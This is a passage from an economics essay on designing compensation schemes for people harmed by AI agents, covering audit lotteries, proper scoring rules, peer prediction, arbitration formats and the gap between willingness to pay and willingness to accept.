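Suppose auditors wrongly reject one in ten of the honest claims they examine. With a fine of 50 and an audit rate of 50%, C has a 5% chance of losing 100 (the fine plus 50 in compensation), for an average loss of 5. If the adjudicator raises the fine to 950 and cuts the audit rate to 5%, the average loss is still 5, but C now has a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. Larger fines therefore save money on audits, but the losses from auditors' mistakes fall on fewer honest claimants, who each lose more.

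*How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?*, the summary of a thesis on insurance audits, points out that someone who dislikes risk may decide not to claim at all. The thesis also finds that wrongful penalties can make an insurer's threat to audit credible, probably because audits then bring in money even when everyone is honest. If an audit costs 8 and the insurer keeps both the unpaid 50 and the fine of 50, a 10% error rate brings in an average of 10 per audit, which more than covers the cost. An adjudicator should not make its threat credible this way, since auditors would profit from their own mistakes.

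A bonus for verified claims is a better solution. If C receives about 11 extra whenever an audit confirms the claim, the errors no longer cost C anything on average.

Auditors may also miss false claims. If they miss one in five, the audit rate needed to stop A from claiming 50 rises from 40% to 50%. Claimants can make such errors more likely by spending money on concealment. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) treats the study of such concealment as one of the field's two main approaches, alongside the study of costly verification.

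Some losses have no exact value for an auditor to find. B might honestly value the missed deadline at 33 when the auditor would put it at 28. A rule that took away B's whole claim for that difference would discourage careful people from filing claims. The adjudicator could allow a margin of error, but claimants would soon learn to ask for the most it permits. The adjudicator could instead use a penalty that grows with the size of the error.

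### Auditing suspicious claims

Insurers rarely choose which claims to audit at random. Instead, they investigate the ones that show warning signs. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, show that this practice is compatible with the theory of random audits. If claimants can't control which warning signs their claims will show, whether they are audited is a matter of chance for them, even if the insurer follows a fixed rule.

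Dionne and colleagues' rule ranks each combination of warning signs by how much more common it is among false claims than among honest ones. The insurer then investigates every claim above a certain level of suspicion. It should set this level low enough to include some claims that it expects to lose money investigating, because investigations also discourage other people from lying. Dionne and colleagues therefore conclude that an insurer shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A flat bonus for each fraud caught would also distort investigators' work by drawing them to the groups in which fraud is easiest to find.

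The researchers fitted the model to car insurance claims at a large European company. About 8% of claims were fraudulent, the average claim cost €1,284, and an investigation cost €280. Thirteen warning signs helped identify fraud. Under the best rule, the company would investigate 9.23% of claims, including 67% of the false ones and 4% of the honest ones. On about 500,000 claims, this would have saved €21 million, or 41% of the company's fraud costs. That figure leaves out any deterrent effect, so the true saving could be larger. It also counts suspected fraud as fraud, which would make it too high if some suspects were honest.

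An audit lottery with the same overall audit rate would examine only about 9% of the false claims. Even so, more than 40% of the claims the rule selects are honest, so this company would investigate over 19,000 honest people. Some groups would also be investigated more often than others. Fraud was more common among people whose car didn't match their income and among those with only third-party cover. Under the model, the company would investigate 6.44% of claims from people with neither trait and 15.84% from a group with one of them.

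An adjudicator couldn't use such a rule immediately for harm by AI agents, because it would need past claims to learn which signs matter. It could start by auditing claims at random, which would give it an unbiased sample to learn from. It should probably keep some random audits after that, since claimants will try to hide any sign they discover. Dionne and colleagues find that a warning sign remains useful if it is still more common in false claims after some people have learned to hide it.

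### What people do when they know the odds

In *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024), 815 online participants saw the result of a virtual coin flip and could earn about $0.50 more by misreporting it. They knew the chance of an audit and what would follow from one. The shares who cheated were:

| Chance of audit | Fine for cheating | Reward for honesty | Share who cheated |
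|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 23.8% |
| 1% | $1 | None | 15.4% |
| 10% | $1 | None | 10.5% |
| 1% | None | $1 | 27.1% |
| 10% | None | $1 | 34.1% |
| 1% | None | $10 | 15.7% |
| 1% | $1 | $10 | 6.8% |

Cheating was profitable on average in every group. With a gain of $0.50 and a fine of $1, removing the profit would have taken an audit rate of 50%. Most people were honest even without audits, though anyone who cared only about money would have cheated. An audit rate of 10% with a fine cut cheating by more than half. An adjudicator may therefore need fewer audits than the formula implies.

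The results for rewards give less support to Border and Sobel's rebates. More than three times as many people cheated when honesty carried a 10% chance of a $1 reward as when cheating carried a 10% chance of a $1 fine, even though both changed the average payoffs equally. Cheating may even have been more common with the reward than with no audits, although a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Cheating was least common when a fine was combined with a rare, large reward, which is closer to what the theory recommends. Henderson suggests that punishment may stand out more to people than reward when a choice has an ethical side, or that fear may change how they decide.

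Each group had only 102 to 126 people. As in some of the die-rolling experiments, the stakes were small and the experimenter could see the result, so claimants with more to gain may behave more like the formula predicts.

### Hearing half the cases

In *A Simple Proposal to Halve Litigation Costs*, Rosenberg and Shavell (2005) also use random selection to save money, but they would dismiss the unexamined claims rather than pay them. Courts would hear a random half of all lawsuits and double the damages in those cases. Injurers would pay the same on average, so their incentive to take care would hardly change.

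Unlike an audit lottery, this proposal pays nothing on claims it doesn't check. Nobody could profit from a false claim without first convincing a court, so the proposal needs no fine for lying, which is an advantage when claimants have little money. For A, B and C, though, the court would hold one and a half hearings on average, compared with about one audit under the lottery with a fine of 50. C would receive either 0 or 100 for a loss of 50, while the audit lottery would pay C 50.

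*Double or Nothing Lawsuits* proposes a voluntary version for harms too small to justify a lawsuit. The victim could take the complaint to an official office, which would either declare it worthless or double its value, with equal probability. If suing costs 15, a victim would not sue over a loss of 10, but a doubled claim of 20 would be worth bringing. An operator whose agent caused many small harms could then no longer count on every victim giving up.

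Courts have also used samples to set awards for people whose cases they never heard. In *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas judge faced 2,298 asbestos claims. He divided the plaintiffs into five groups by disease, held 160 trials, and gave everyone else the average award for their group. Friedman (1996), in *More Justice for Less Money*, accepts this as a reasonable way to estimate the total but objects to how it divided the money. Some plaintiffs in the sample received nothing, possibly because they smoked, and that lowered the awards of non-smokers with the same disease. In *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability*, Rosenberg argues that courts could even sample claims that have nothing in common except the defendant.

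Friedman would keep the small number of trials but let the defendant choose the cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer states a claim for each client. The court tries the chosen cases, works out the average ratio of award to claim, and awards every plaintiff that fraction of their claim. Suppose the lawyer for A, B and C claims 10, 30 and 100. The operator, as defendant, chooses C's case, and the court awards 50, so the ratio is one half. The three then receive 5, 15 and 50, which is 70 in total. If the lawyer had claimed their true losses of 10, 30 and 50, they would have received 90.

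The scheme depends on a defendant who can tell which claims are inflated. If the operator had to pick one of the three cases at random, the ratio would average five sixths and the total payment would average about 117, so inflating C's claim would be profitable. Friedman expects investigators to estimate what a case is worth far more cheaply than a trial could. That is plausible for asbestos disease, where there are medical records, but less so for a private index that only C has used.

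### When accuracy is worth paying for

The adjudicator could avoid auditing individual losses by paying each user the average loss of 30. *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) argues that the value of a more accurate figure depends on what the injurer knew, or could have learned, before acting. If the agent could have checked how fragile C's index was, a charge of 50 gives the operator a reason to have the agent check and take more care. If the agent could not have found out, the operator will take the same care whether it expects to pay the users 10, 30 and 50 or 30 each.

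In that case, more accurate figures would change only who receives the money. That matters for compensating C in full, but not for incentives, which are the subject of Kaplow and Shavell's analysis.

They also warn that the parties will usually spend too much on proof. C would pay an expert 9 to raise an award by 10, and the operator would pay 9 to prevent it, so together they would spend 18 disputing 10. The adjudicator can limit this waste by using its own auditors and refusing to reopen small differences. Where the agent couldn't have foreseen who would lose most, a small random sample of audits is enough to set the operator's total charge. Any further audits are for the claimants' benefit, and the adjudicator can decide how many to pay for by estimating how far an average payment would be from people's true losses.

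## Scoring a claim against measurements and other reports

A scoring rule makes a payment depend on how close a report comes to a later measurement or to other people's reports. One example is a penalty that grows with the size of a claimant's error. A scoring rule is "proper" if people expect their best score when they report what they believe.

The best-known example deducts the square of the error. Suppose an assessor will measure the cost of B's missed deadline next month, and B thinks the result is equally likely to be 20 or 40. If B reports 30, the squared error will be 100 either way. If B reports 40, it will be 0 or 400, which averages 200. In general, the average squared error is

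(r − average measurement)² + variance of the measurement

B's report affects only the first term, so B does best by reporting the average, 30. The assessor can therefore be wrong in individual cases, as long as the measurements are right on average.

### When the report also sets the compensation

This works for forecasters, who are paid only for accuracy. A claimant also wants compensation. Suppose the adjudicator pays B whatever B reports, measures the loss with probability q, and then deducts k times the squared error. Raising the report by one unit brings B one more unit of compensation and adds about 2qk(r − l) to the expected penalty. The two balance at

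r = l + 1/(2qk)

With q = 0.1 and k = 0.5, B reports 40 for a loss of 30. A and C also exaggerate by 10, reporting 20 and 60, because the excess doesn't depend on the loss. Each of them gains 10 by exaggerating and loses 5 in expected penalties. A quadratic penalty rises slowly at first, so the first few units of exaggeration add very little to it.

A harsher penalty reduces exaggeration but also punishes honest claimants for the assessor's mistakes. With k = 5, B would exaggerate by only 1. But if B honestly reported 30 and the assessor estimated 20, B would owe 500.

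Varying the odds of a check doesn't solve the problem either. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher retests some of them. In one scheme, the teacher gives unchecked students the score they report, perhaps with a fixed bonus, and applies a quadratic scoring rule to the rest. Students then have reason to be honest only if the teacher checks everyone.

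### Two repairs

The adjudicator can predict the excess and correct for it. Since each claim is 10 too high and the expected penalty is 5, deducting 5 from every claim gives each user their true loss on average. B reports 40, receives 35 and expects to lose 5 in penalties. But if B honestly reports 30, B receives only 25. The die-rolling experiments suggest that many people would report honestly, and the deduction would underpay all of them. It would also underpay claimants who dislike risk, since they exaggerate by less than 10.

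The other repair is to pay for accuracy separately. The adjudicator could give all three users the flat 30 and add a small bonus for a report close to the later measurement. The users would then report honestly, and the adjudicator could use their reports to set the operator's charge. But C would still be about 20 short.

To compensate users individually without measuring every loss, the adjudicator has to cancel the gain from exaggerating. It can pay each claim in full, measure the loss with probability q, and, when it does measure, take back any overstatement divided by q. If q is 0.1, overstating by 10 brings B an extra 10 for certain and costs B 100 in one case out of ten. If the measurement shows that B understated the loss, the adjudicator pays B the shortfall divided by q. B's average compensation then equals the true loss whatever B reports, so even a tiny quadratic penalty for misreporting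 makes honesty B's best choice. But if q is 0.1 and the assessor's figure is 10 too low, an honest B has to repay 100.

Meir and colleagues propose a rule that uses the same principle, under which larger reports face more checks. If losses range from 0 to 100, the adjudicator measures a reported loss of r with probability r/100. An unchecked claimant receives r + 25, and a checked one receives twice the measured loss minus 75. For honest users this gives:

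| User | True loss | Chance of a check | Paid if unchecked | Paid if checked | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 35 | −55 | 26 |
| B | 30 | 30% | 55 | −15 | 34 |
| C | 50 | 50% | 75 | 25 | 50 |

The rule requires 0.9 checks on average, slightly fewer than the audit lottery with a fine of 50, and it works even when measurements are imprecise. But it pays 110 for a harm of 90, gives 25 to someone who lost nothing, and occasionally makes an honest A pay 55. Other versions overpay less but need more checks or larger penalties. Meir and colleagues suspect that if measurements are imprecise and no claimant can ever owe money, no rule works better than checking some claimants for certain and paying everyone else the maximum.

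Exact measurements make the task much easier. In simulations with American college admission scores, exact checks on 20% of students were enough to keep the average excess over the deserved grade below 5% of the top grade, with no penalty harsher than a grade of zero. Imprecise checks did worse, even with high penalties.

Meir and colleagues also describe a case where honest reports need no checks. Suppose the adjudicator knows from system logs that one user lost 10, one lost 30 and one lost 50, but not who lost what. If two users report 50, the adjudicator checks both and scores their reports. In the only equilibrium, everyone is honest and nobody is checked. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism, because a designer is unlikely to know exactly how many people had each loss.

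### Scores as the cost of bad decisions

Scoring rules are closely related to the Groves payments that make users honest before a reorganisation. When C faced a random offer, C's average profit from reporting r was (2500 − (r − 50)²)/200. This is a quadratic scoring rule, although nobody measures C's loss. With a bigger error, C wrongly accepts or refuses more offers, and the worst of these mistakes cost more, so the total cost rises with the square of the error.

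In *A Groves-Like Mechanism in Risk Assessment*, Page used the analogy to turn Groves payments into a new way of eliciting probability estimates, and showed that proper scoring rules fit the same framework. The connection also explains why claimants exaggerate when the adjudicator pays them what they report. The report then sets the size of the payment, which it never does under the random-offer rule.

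Measurements may also come too late to be useful. B might say that the missed deadline will drive away a major customer, which nobody can confirm for years. Page's *Incentive Compatibility in Risk Assessment Mechanisms* deals with rare and unique events by scoring competing assessors on "indicator events" linked to the one that matters. For example, B could predict how many orders the customer will place next month. Scoring that prediction gives B a reason to forecast the orders honestly, but the adjudicator still has to decide how much they indicate about the eventual loss.

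### Betting on the other claimants

If nobody can measure a loss, the adjudicator may still be able to compare reports. Suppose two users each lose either 10 or 50, and the two losses are the same 80% of the time. Each user then thinks the other probably lost the same amount. Users who lost 50 therefore have different expectations from users who lost 10, and the adjudicator can use this difference to tell them apart.

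The payment rule pays 10 for a report of 10. For a report of 50, it pays 63.33 if the other user also reports 50 and charges 3.33 otherwise. Suppose the other user is honest. Someone who lost 50 then has a 0.8 chance that the other user also reports 50, so they expect 0.8 × 63.33 − 0.2 × 3.33 = 50 from reporting truthfully. Someone who lost 10 would expect only 10 from reporting 50, so they gain nothing by lying. On average, each user receives exactly what they lost.

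In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) applied this idea to auctions where bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks. They worked out when the seller can expect to earn as much as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay.

The bets grow as the connection between losses weakens:

| Chance that the two losses match | Payment if both report 50 | Payment if only one reports 50 |
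|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.33 | −3.33 |
| 55% | 230 | −170 |
| 51% | 1,030 | −970 |

In the last case, an honest user who lost 50 has a 49% chance of owing another 970. Pesendorfer thinks such bets might be reasonable for oil companies bidding for drilling rights, but not for small claimants seeking compensation for pollution. The original result fails if participants dislike risk or can't be made to pay, according to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003).

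The method also works only if people with different losses have different expectations about everyone else. A and C may know equally well how the reorganisation went, and their losses may differ only because C keeps a large index in the store. They would expect the same reports from other users, so no bet could separate them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, identify this as a general weakness, because the result depends on being able to infer people's preferences from their beliefs about others.

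### Bets without negative payments

Pesendorfer's version never makes a claimant pay. Suppose each user loses either 50 or nothing, and every possible share of harmed users is equally likely. The adjudicator pays for a report of 50 only if all the other users report 50 too.

With 10 users, a harmed user estimates an 18% chance that all the others were harmed. A prize of 275, paid only when everyone reports a loss, therefore covers the user's loss of 50 on average. An unharmed user estimates the chance at only 1.8%, so a false report would earn 5 on average. The adjudicator can remove this incentive to lie by giving unharmed users an average of 5, paid only when everyone reports no loss. With 100 users, the prize rises to 2,525, but a false report would earn only 0.50 on average.

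If losses were independent, a false report would be worth the full 50 no matter how many users there were, and Rob's impossibility result follows from this. In Pesendorfer's model, the cost of keeping each unharmed user honest shrinks as the group grows, so the firm's revenue can cover all the payments and the plant operates when it should.

The scheme covers each person's loss only on average. Among 100 users, someone who lost 50 has about a 2% chance of receiving 2,525 and otherwise gets nothing. If even one user lost nothing or makes a mistake on the form, none of the others are paid. The scheme also requires some chance that almost everyone is harmed. If the share of harmed users is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80% and is never higher, a false report is still worth at least 8.33, even in a huge group.

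The adjudicator takes a risk too, because it must occasionally pay the prize to everyone at once. Pesendorfer also considers a stricter rule under which payments can never exceed the firm's revenue. Under that rule, the plant still operates some of the time if the group is large enough.

### Peer prediction

The adjudicator could ask claimants about something that affected everyone and pay a modest bonus for answers that predict what others say. This approach, called peer prediction, doesn't require claimants to stake money on their losses, as bets between them do. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced a version in 2005.

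Suppose the adjudicator wants to know whether the reorganisation took the store offline for a long or a short time. Users saw only part of the outage, but any two of them have the same impression 80% of the time, and both impressions are equally common. The procedure is as follows:

1. A answers "long" or "short".
2. The adjudicator turns A's answer into a forecast of B's. If A answers "long", the forecast is an 80% chance that B does too. If A answers "short", it is 20%.
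3. The adjudicator scores the forecast against B's actual answer and pays A 10 × (1 − the squared error).

If A thinks the outage was long and B is honest, A expects 8.40 from answering "long" and 4.80 from answering "short". A therefore has reason to be honest, even though nobody checks how long the outage lasted.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which uses the method to explain why an attempt to elicit honest grades failed, points out two limitations. A's answer must be statistically related to B's, or A will give whichever answer is most likely to score well. Honesty is also only one of many equilibria. For example, if every user always says "long", each earns 9.60, more than they would by being honest.

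The adjudicator also has to know the 80% figure in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum avoids this by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 70% of users answer that the outage was long and predict that 80% of the others will agree, while the other 30% predict that 20% will say "long". The average prediction is 62%, so "long" is more common than predicted and earns a bonus. People tend to see their own experience as typical, so someone who saw a long outage expects others to underestimate how many people will report one.

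Prelec's proof requires infinitely many participants. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes found a version that works with three. Suppose B predicts a 60% chance that another user will say "long". If A says "long", the adjudicator raises the prediction to 100%, and if A says "short", it lowers it to 20%. It then scores the adjusted prediction against C's answer. The two adjusted predictions are equally far from 60%, so A should say "long" only if, after taking B's prediction into account, A thinks the chance that C says "long" is above 60%.

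These methods work for questions about a shared event, such as how long an outage lasted or whether the agent gave any warning. They can't show that C's index cost 50 to rebuild, because A and B know nothing about it. If the adjudicator rewarded C for matching the others, C would do best to report a typical loss.

Claimants also care how the adjudicator uses their answers. Meir and colleagues classify truth serums as a solution for people who don't care how their answers are used, but who may lack information or need a reason to make an effort. In the example above, A risks only 3.60 by lying. If saying "long" would increase A's compensation by 20, the bonus wouldn't keep A honest. The adjudicator would do better to ask users of the store who have no claim.

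### When everyone gives the same false answer

Later methods reduce the reward for everyone giving the same answer every time. They ask about several events and score users by how often their answers agree, minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose half of all outages are long, and honest users agree about the same outage 80% of the time. Their answers about two different outages match only 50% of the time, so they score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Users who always say "long" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

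Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a way around this defence. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. Instead of reading an essay, students can base the grade on its length, which varies between essays but is obvious to everyone. Similarly, users could agree to say "long" whenever an incident has an even reference number. Their reports would always match for the same incident and match half the time for different ones, so they would score 0.5 without needing to remember anything about the outages.

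Gao and colleagues prove that if a rule relies only on participants' reports and doesn't require the designer to know the relevant probabilities, it can't guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium that pays everyone best. Several experimental studies found that participants were honest, but another found that they settled on uninformative answers.

The remedy is to compare some answers with those of a trusted assessor. Gao and colleagues show that paying a constant amount for the unchecked answers works better than using peer prediction for them. Suppose a user values the time and effort of assessing an outage carefully at 2, and careful assessment raises the expected reward by 10 if the assessor checks the answer. Checking 20% of answers is then enough to make careful work worthwhile, whatever other users do. With peer prediction, the adjudicator also has to check enough answers to outweigh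 the reward for giving the same false answer as everyone else. For all the methods of this general kind that Gao and colleagues knew of, this takes at least as many checks as constant payment does.

Their result assumes that rewards cost the designer nothing, as with grades or points, and that participants have no stake in the answer. A claimant does have a stake, like a student grading their own essay. Checks would then also have to outweigh the extra compensation from overstating a loss, so the problem of inflated reports would return.

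Users may care about more than their average score, for example if the adjudicator pays a bonus only to those who score above a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) requires honesty to give users the best chance of exceeding any given score. The paper finds that no existing method naturally meets this condition without strong assumptions, and proposes one that does for questions with two possible answers.

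*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the condition to rankings. Each person ranks several items and is rewarded for each pair that a randomly chosen person ranks the same way. In many standard statistical models, ranking honestly then gives the best chance of exceeding any given score. An adjudicator could use this to have people rank five outages by damage, but the rankings wouldn't give a monetary loss for any of them.

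People can also report one after another. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a design that may end at random after any report and pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the last one. Honesty is an equilibrium even though nobody ever learns the truth. The paper's own design also lets people submit evidence without making a forecast. When an AI agent causes harm, this might encourage people who have no claim themselves to share logs they hold.

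### When two losses are identical

An agent might delete two users' copies of the same licensed dataset. Both users know the replacement cost, say 50, but the adjudicator doesn't. Kaushik Basu's traveller's dilemma describes the same situation, with two travellers claiming compensation from an airline for identical antiques. In the original version, the airline pays both claims in full if they match. If they differ, each traveller receives the lower amount, and the one who claimed more pays the other $2.

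This rule leads to claims that are too low. If both users claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better by claiming 98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to claim the lowest amount allowed, even if the antiques are worth far more.

Caffera and colleagues redesign the rule so that claims stop falling when they reach the true loss. The airline pays everyone the lowest claim and occasionally inspects one claim, usually the highest, fining the claimant only if it proves false. Suppose the chance of an inspection is 6%, the fine is 10, and the true loss is 50. If both users claim 100, each expects to pay 0.30 in fines. A user who claims 99.99 instead gives up 0.01 in compensation but is less likely to be inspected, which lowers the expected fine by 0.10. The other user has the same incentive, so no inflated claim is stable. Once both claim 50, neither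 can be fined, and a lower claim would only reduce the payment.

The process works only if claims can fall in small steps. If claims had to be whole numbers, undercutting by 1 would cost more than it saved, and both users could keep claiming 100. The process also fails if all the claimants collude, though it can withstand collusion among some of them. Caffera and colleagues give an example that allows for small differences in loss by paying each person's own claim if the two claims are close enough. But if A lost 10 and C lost 50, paying both the lower claim would leave C 40 short.

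### When both sides name a figure

The operator can also provide a figure for comparison. Courts often hear one expert chosen by each side and settle on a value in between, which encourages both sides to exaggerate. *Valuation Averaging* (Sharfman, 2003) quotes a judge who thought a company was worth between $90 million and $100 million, but set its value at $96,856,850 and called such precision "a total absurdity".

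In final-offer arbitration, also called baseball arbitration, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. In the "nighttime" version, the arbitrator first estimates the amount without seeing the offers, and the closer offer wins. If the arbitrator estimates C's loss at 50, an operator's offer of 30 beats C's demand for 80.

This limits exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose both sides think the arbitrator's estimate is equally likely to be anything between 40 and 60. C then does best by asking for 60 and the operator by offering 40. C is equally likely to receive either amount, even if both sides know the loss is 50. The less certain the arbitrator's estimate, the further apart the offers will be. Sharfman notes that professional valuations of companies can be off by 15% to 30%, so parties who dislike risk may prefer to split the difference. Final offers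 may still help people settle. In an experiment Sharfman cites, the information conveyed by the offers reduced the dispute rate by 27%.

Sharfman's own proposal, valuation averaging, is based on a contract between the drug companies Merck and Schering-Plough. For a dispute between two parties, it works as follows:

1. Each side submits a valuation supported by credible evidence. If both are within 12% of their average, the court uses the average.
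2. Otherwise, a neutral expert provides a third valuation. If it lies outside the range of the first two, the court averages it with the nearer one.
3. If it lies between them, the court averages it with whichever of the two valuations are within 30% of it.

Suppose the expert would value C's loss at 50 and the operator says 35. If C claims 70, the court ignores the claim because it is more than 30% above the expert's figure, and awards the average of 50 and 35, which is 42.50. If C claims 65, the claim is within the limit, and the court awards the average of all three figures, which is 50.

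In a similar example by Sharfman, each side misstates the loss by exactly 30% in its own favor, so the errors cancel out and the award is accurate even though the reports aren't. If C honestly claims 50 while the operator says 35, C receives only 45. The two sides' figures are also too far apart for the court to do without the expert, although Sharfman expects uncertainty about the expert's valuation to bring some parties closer together.

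Both procedures require someone neutral who can estimate the loss reasonably well. Sharfman would limit valuation averaging to disputes over at least $5,000, so that the amount at stake justifies the cost of an expert. An agent that causes many small losses could stay below that minimum in every case.

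## Losses that an auditor cannot measure

Random audits, scoring rules and final offers all require someone other than the claimant to measure the loss at least roughly. But if an auditor can measure a loss easily, the adjudicator hardly needs the claimant's report. The report matters most when only the claimant knows what was lost, but in that case an auditor has nothing to check it against.

Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, calls a thing replaceable if its owner believes the market offers an equivalent. The price of that equivalent then fully compensates the owner. C's index is replaceable, since C can hire someone to rebuild it for 50 and show an auditor the invoice. The loss of something irreplaceable is harder for an auditor to measure.

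### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent clearing disk space deletes a family's only copies of twenty years of photographs. An auditor can confirm from the logs that the archive existed, but only the family would have paid much for it. *A Simple Theory of Complex Valuation* (Casey and Simon-Kerr, 2015) argues that courts should treat valuation as ordinary fact-finding and infer the value that a relevant community places on an asset. This makes sense for a company with many possible buyers, but for family photographs the relevant community is the family, which is also the claimant. Casey and Simon-Kerr would have judges either adopt one expert's method or rule against the side with the burden of proof, so a family with no method to offer would probably lose.

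Suppose an agent forwards a claimant's private messages to their colleagues. An auditor can list the recipients and check whether the claimant lost a job, but can't measure embarrassment or lost trust. Collecting evidence may also add to the harm, because the claimant has to let more people read the messages to show how damaging they were.

If a delivery robot controlled by an agent breaks a pedestrian's wrist, doctors can confirm the fracture, but only the patient knows how much it hurts. Courts still award damages for pain, and the amounts vary widely. Arlen cites a study of awards for pain before death in which the average was $83,700 and the median was $28,500, in 1987 dollars. Differences in how the victims died explained only some of the variation.

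If a robot kills a pedestrian, the person who lost the most can't report that loss. Relatives can claim for lost income and for their own grief, but no payment to them makes the victim as well off as before.

Arlen argues that injurers should generally pay for irreplaceable losses, which leave people worse off just as financial losses do. The exception is a loss so small that estimating it costs more than the estimate is worth. Even then, the estimate may influence everyone who could cause a similar loss, so it might be worth setting a value for photo archives, for example, even if agents rarely delete one.

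### Paying to avoid a loss and being paid to bear it

A person's *willingness to pay* is the most they would give to avoid a loss, and their *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to bear it. Both are about 50 for C's index, but they may be far apart for an irreplaceable loss like the photographs, partly because people can pay only what they have. A family with 5,000 in savings can't offer more than that to save its photographs, but it can turn down 50,000 as compensation for losing them.

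A gap also appears for cheap objects, where wealth hardly matters. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the other half buy them. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half the mugs should have changed hands. Only a fifth of the expected trades took place, and the median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay. The same students had just traded tokens with fixed cash values as predicted, so confusion about the market probably wasn't the cause.

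Sellers might still have asked for more to push up the price. The researchers therefore ran a version with 59 students and a randomly drawn price, as in the random-offer rule, so exaggerating couldn't help. The median seller asked for $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

A further experiment added choosers, who didn't own a mug but, like the sellers, would go home with either a mug or cash. The median seller wanted $7.12, but the median chooser wanted only $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Being given the mug first more than doubled the price people put on it. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this "endowment effect" to people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone whose property an agent destroys is in the seller's position, but never agreed to sell.

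### Is the gap a misunderstanding?

Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that participants misunderstood how experimenters were measuring their valuations. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, they gave participants anonymity, practice and extensive training in the random-offer rule, and the gap between what people would pay for an item and what they would accept to give it up disappeared.

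Researchers disagree about how far this result extends. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used similar training and still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had made no obvious mistakes in paid practice rounds. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) confirmed that the gap vanished for mugs but found that it persisted for lotteries, as Plott and Zeiler's own unpublished data also showed. In their reply, *The Willingness to Pay* (2011), Plott and Zeiler maintain that experimenters can turn the gap for ordinary goods on and off by changing the procedure. But *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* identified which participants understood the random-offer rule and concluded that the gap doesn't depend on misunderstanding it.

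Training probably reduces the gap for mugs, which anyone can replace for a few dollars. This is little help to an adjudicator dealing with lost photographs, and claimants won't have had the training.

An adjudicator who doubled what people would pay might get a reasonable average, but the result would be a poor guide to what any one claimant had lost. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates and found that people weigh losses 1.955 times as heavily as equal gains on average. But Chapman, Dean and colleagues, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults using real incentives and found little connection between loss aversion and the gap between what people would pay for a lottery and what they would accept to give it up. People's willingness to pay was also, at best,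 weakly correlated with their willingness to accept.

### How large the gap can be

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies and divided average willingness to accept by average willingness to pay in each experiment. The mean ratio was 7.17 and the median 2.60. It depended strongly on what people were valuing:

| What people valued | Mean ratio |
|---|---|
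| Public and non-market goods | 10.41 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 1.95 |

Later reviews put the overall average nearer 3 and the average for health and safety at about 5, but the gap is still larger for things without a market. An adjudicator most needs a claimant's report when the loss involves such things.

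Haggling doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Experiments with real money gave ratios similar to those with hypothetical questions, and methods that rewarded honesty gave higher ratios than other methods. Students had lower ratios than the general public, so the gap isn't limited to students. The averages may be too low, because some studies discarded answers from people who said no sum would be enough.

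### When a high claim is honest

Suppose the family would have paid at most 500 to stop the agent from deleting their photographs, but would not have given them up for less than 5,000. A claim for 5,000 is then truthful, because the loss is the sum that would leave the family as well off as before, and they judge that 500 would not be enough.

An auditor will mostly find evidence of what the family was willing to pay. For example, the family may have turned down a backup service that cost 20 a year when the chance of losing the photographs was 1% a year. The auditor might conclude that the photographs were worth less than 2,000, because 1% of 2,000 is 20. But a family willing to pay only 500 to prevent certain deletion had no reason to buy the service, even if it would have demanded far more than 2,000 to give up the photographs. An audit lottery that treated the higher claim as false would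 fine an honest family.

For losses that an auditor cannot measure, the adjudicator should have auditors check whether the photographs existed and whether copies survive, but should not penalise people for the value they state. But under this approach, a dishonest family could claim 10,000 and give the same explanation.

According to Arlen, willingness to accept is the right measure when a stranger causes the harm and the law makes injurers pay regardless of fault, because such a law treats the victim as having a right to be free from harm. A promise to leave no one worse off requires the same measure. Willingness to pay may suit customers who buy safety through a higher product price, or people who all expose one another to similar risks. An operator's own customers might be buying safety this way, but a pedestrian or a family with no connection to the operator is not.

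The choice of measure can also change the decision to go ahead with an action. If deleting the archive would gain the operator 2,000, the deletion looks worthwhile when the loss is measured at 500 and harmful when it is measured at 5,000. In a similar example from Horowitz and McConnell, a ratio of about 7 suggests, roughly, that seven times as much land would escape development if the public owned the development rights as would if it had to buy them from landowners.

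### What asking beforehand can do

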